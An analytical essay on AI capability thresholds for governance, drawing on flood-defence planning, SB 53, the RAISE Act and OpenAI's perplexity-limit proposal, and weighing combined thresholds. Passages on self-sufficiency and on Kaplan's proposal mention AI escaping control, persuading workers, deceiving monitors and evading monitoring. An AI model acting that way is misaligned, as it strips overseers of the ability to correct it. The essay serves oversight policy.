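The Thames planners have had some trouble of this kind. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full update of the plan moved the deadline for adapting the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding what to do about the Barrier from 2050 to 2040. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* adds that the upgrades will take significantly longer than planners had thought. The agency owns just 12% of the defences, so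 many other owners must also act. Still, the planners found these problems well over a decade before either deadline, which counts in the method's favour.

AI leaves much less room for error. Suppose a government wants to have inspectors in place before AI can do research projects that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, and needs 18 months to recruit and train them. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months, the government has to start recruiting when AI can do 28-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, recruiting has to start when AI can do tasks of about seven hours. A government that expected the slower pace and waited for 28-hour tasks would have its inspectors in place almost eight months too late.

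When change is fast, people may need to set a threshold far below the level that worries them, when the danger looks least convincing. They can also shorten the time they need to prepare. A government could train inspectors early, or pass a law now that takes effect when AI reaches a stated level.

### Substitutes for AGI

A threshold is useful in a plan like this if people can observe it in time and crossing it calls for a particular action. The milestones proposed in place of AGI meet these conditions to different degrees.

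*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides transformative AI into levels. It keeps the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes society about as much as a single technology such as electricity did, and uses "radically transformative AI" for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It describes a change by how many areas of life are affected, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden the change is. Nuclear weapons, for example, suddenly and fundamentally changed war between great powers but affected far fewer parts of life than electricity did.

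These levels make forecasts clearer, but most would be poor triggers for action. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as transformative only if it is irreversible, which people can rarely confirm until long afterwards. The highest level is also too broad to give anyone a specific task, whereas a defence ministry could prepare for a narrower change, such as their example of drone swarms transforming war.

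They also note that radical transformations have always followed technologies that were merely transformative, such as the domestication of plants and the steam engine. If AI follows this pattern, transformative AI will give some warning of a radical transformation. But the pattern is based on only two cases, and an intelligence explosion inside a few companies could break it.

The action to take is clearer for full automation of AI research. A company that no longer needs human researchers should have to show that people can still check the work. Its staff could probably see this milestone coming by tracking which tasks AI completes and how often people have to correct it. Outsiders would find that much harder, judging by the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic. A threshold at partial automation would be safer, because a company could lose the ability to check its research while people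 were still doing part of it.

Earlier in 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than AGI. The term means a population of AI systems that, with the machines they run, could survive and grow indefinitely even if every human died. Cotra thought such a population was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

Nobody can test self-sufficiency directly, but outsiders could see much of the evidence, because the mines and chip factories that AI would have to run are large and take years to build. An inspector could list the steps in making a chip and count how many still need human workers. However, self-sufficiency comes very late for a trigger. By then, an AI system that had escaped control would no longer need people to keep it running, so it makes sense to act earlier to prevent self-sufficiency, perhaps by requiring people to stay in charge of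 some essential steps. Even that might not be enough, because people could pass the point of no return earlier if AI could pay or persuade human workers to do whatever it couldn't yet do itself.

### Thresholds already in use

AI companies have written thresholds into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for AI that improves AI. AI would reach the "High" level if its help was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. If AI reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

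The early sign of the Critical level was an AI agent better than human research scientists. The late sign was a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If "several" means four, OpenAI could confirm the late sign only after making as much progress as it would have made in 20 months at the 2024 pace. The early sign is therefore much more useful, although it is easier to dispute.

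Another problem is that a precise threshold doesn't settle much when the measurement is very uncertain. METR's estimate fell close to Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" but had a wide margin of error, so Cotra could argue that Anthropic had already crossed it, though the company had not said so.

California and New York have passed AI laws that apply whether or not AGI has arrived. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover how a company uses its models internally (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*), which is where an intelligence explosion would probably start. Large developers have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California, and will have to do so within 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New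 York RAISE Act*, 2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" behind California's SB 53. If governments act too early, they may get stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may expose people to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, much as the Thames monitoring does. Singer and colleagues think the state will still need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

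Laws also have lead times. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate at some research tasks in seven months.

SB 53 defines a frontier model partly by whether its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. Developers can measure this without deciding whether a model is intelligent, which makes it a good threshold for coordination. But it may no longer identify the most capable models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many governments were writing rules on the assumption that progress would come from larger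 training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

The law applies to any developer that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so a company that has trained one large model can't escape it by training the next one more efficiently. But duties that apply to individual models might not cover the more efficient model, and a new company that has never trained a large model could fall outside the law altogether.

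### A series of limits on one scale

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

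OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen.

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

Better models have lower loss and perplexity. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in four every time, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens.

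OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods for improving AI draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. This makes perplexity a plausible measure of something basic. Lorica (2026) agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up remarkably well while many other tests have become obsolete. Cotra called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

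Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

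| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most. A very low loss is therefore a good reason to stop, but a higher loss doesn't show that it is safe to continue.

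Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the measure. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could, at almost no cost, change its training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

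Companies can't yet compare their scores either, because each measures loss on its own text and in its own units. An outside auditor could partly solve this by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating the loss per character. But a company could still weaken its pretrained model on purpose and restore the lost ability later.

It is also unclear where to set the thresholds. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Although an engineer can calculate how high the Thames must rise to flow over a wall, nobody can calculate the perplexity at which AI becomes able to deceive the people monitoring it.

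More usefully, OpenAI's proposal says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This resembles an adaptation tipping point because it describes when a safeguard stops working. But Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't.

Kaplan would replace the single measure with three: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These look like better signals, partly because two of the three are directly about losing control. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies, since outsiders can't test unreleased models.

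### Whether several thresholds repeat the faults of one

Several thresholds can be as vague as one. If nobody can say whether AI has crossed a line called "AGI", people may also disagree about each of the five levels that replace it. Thresholds on a single scale also share that scale's faults. If reinforcement learning makes perplexity misleading, every threshold based on perplexity could fail for the same reason.

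Using several thresholds adds a difficulty that using one doesn't. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that equal steps on an index of ability needn't represent equal increases in ability. To set one threshold, people only need to know that a score of 150 means more ability than 140, but to space out several, they also need to know whether the step from 150 to 160 is more dangerous than the step from 140 to 150.

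Thresholds based on different measures can make up for each other's errors, but the result depends on how people combine them. Suppose each threshold has a 30% chance of missing a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent.

| Companies pause when AI crosses | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The only threshold | 30% | 10% |
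| Any one of three | 3% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 22% | 3% |
| All three | 66% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three does better than a single threshold on both counts. Requiring all three is much worse at catching danger, but a company that wanted to keep going could easily present it as the most careful use of the evidence. If all three thresholds used the same measure, their errors would coincide, and using three would be little better than using one.

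More thresholds also give companies more to renegotiate. Limits that can loosen as safety improves are sensible in principle, but they offer less protection than a simple line against companies loosening them in small steps. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company that paused when AI crossed any one of three thresholds would face that disadvantage more often than rivals that waited for all three, so companies would have to agree on how to combine the thresholds as well as on the thresholds themselves.
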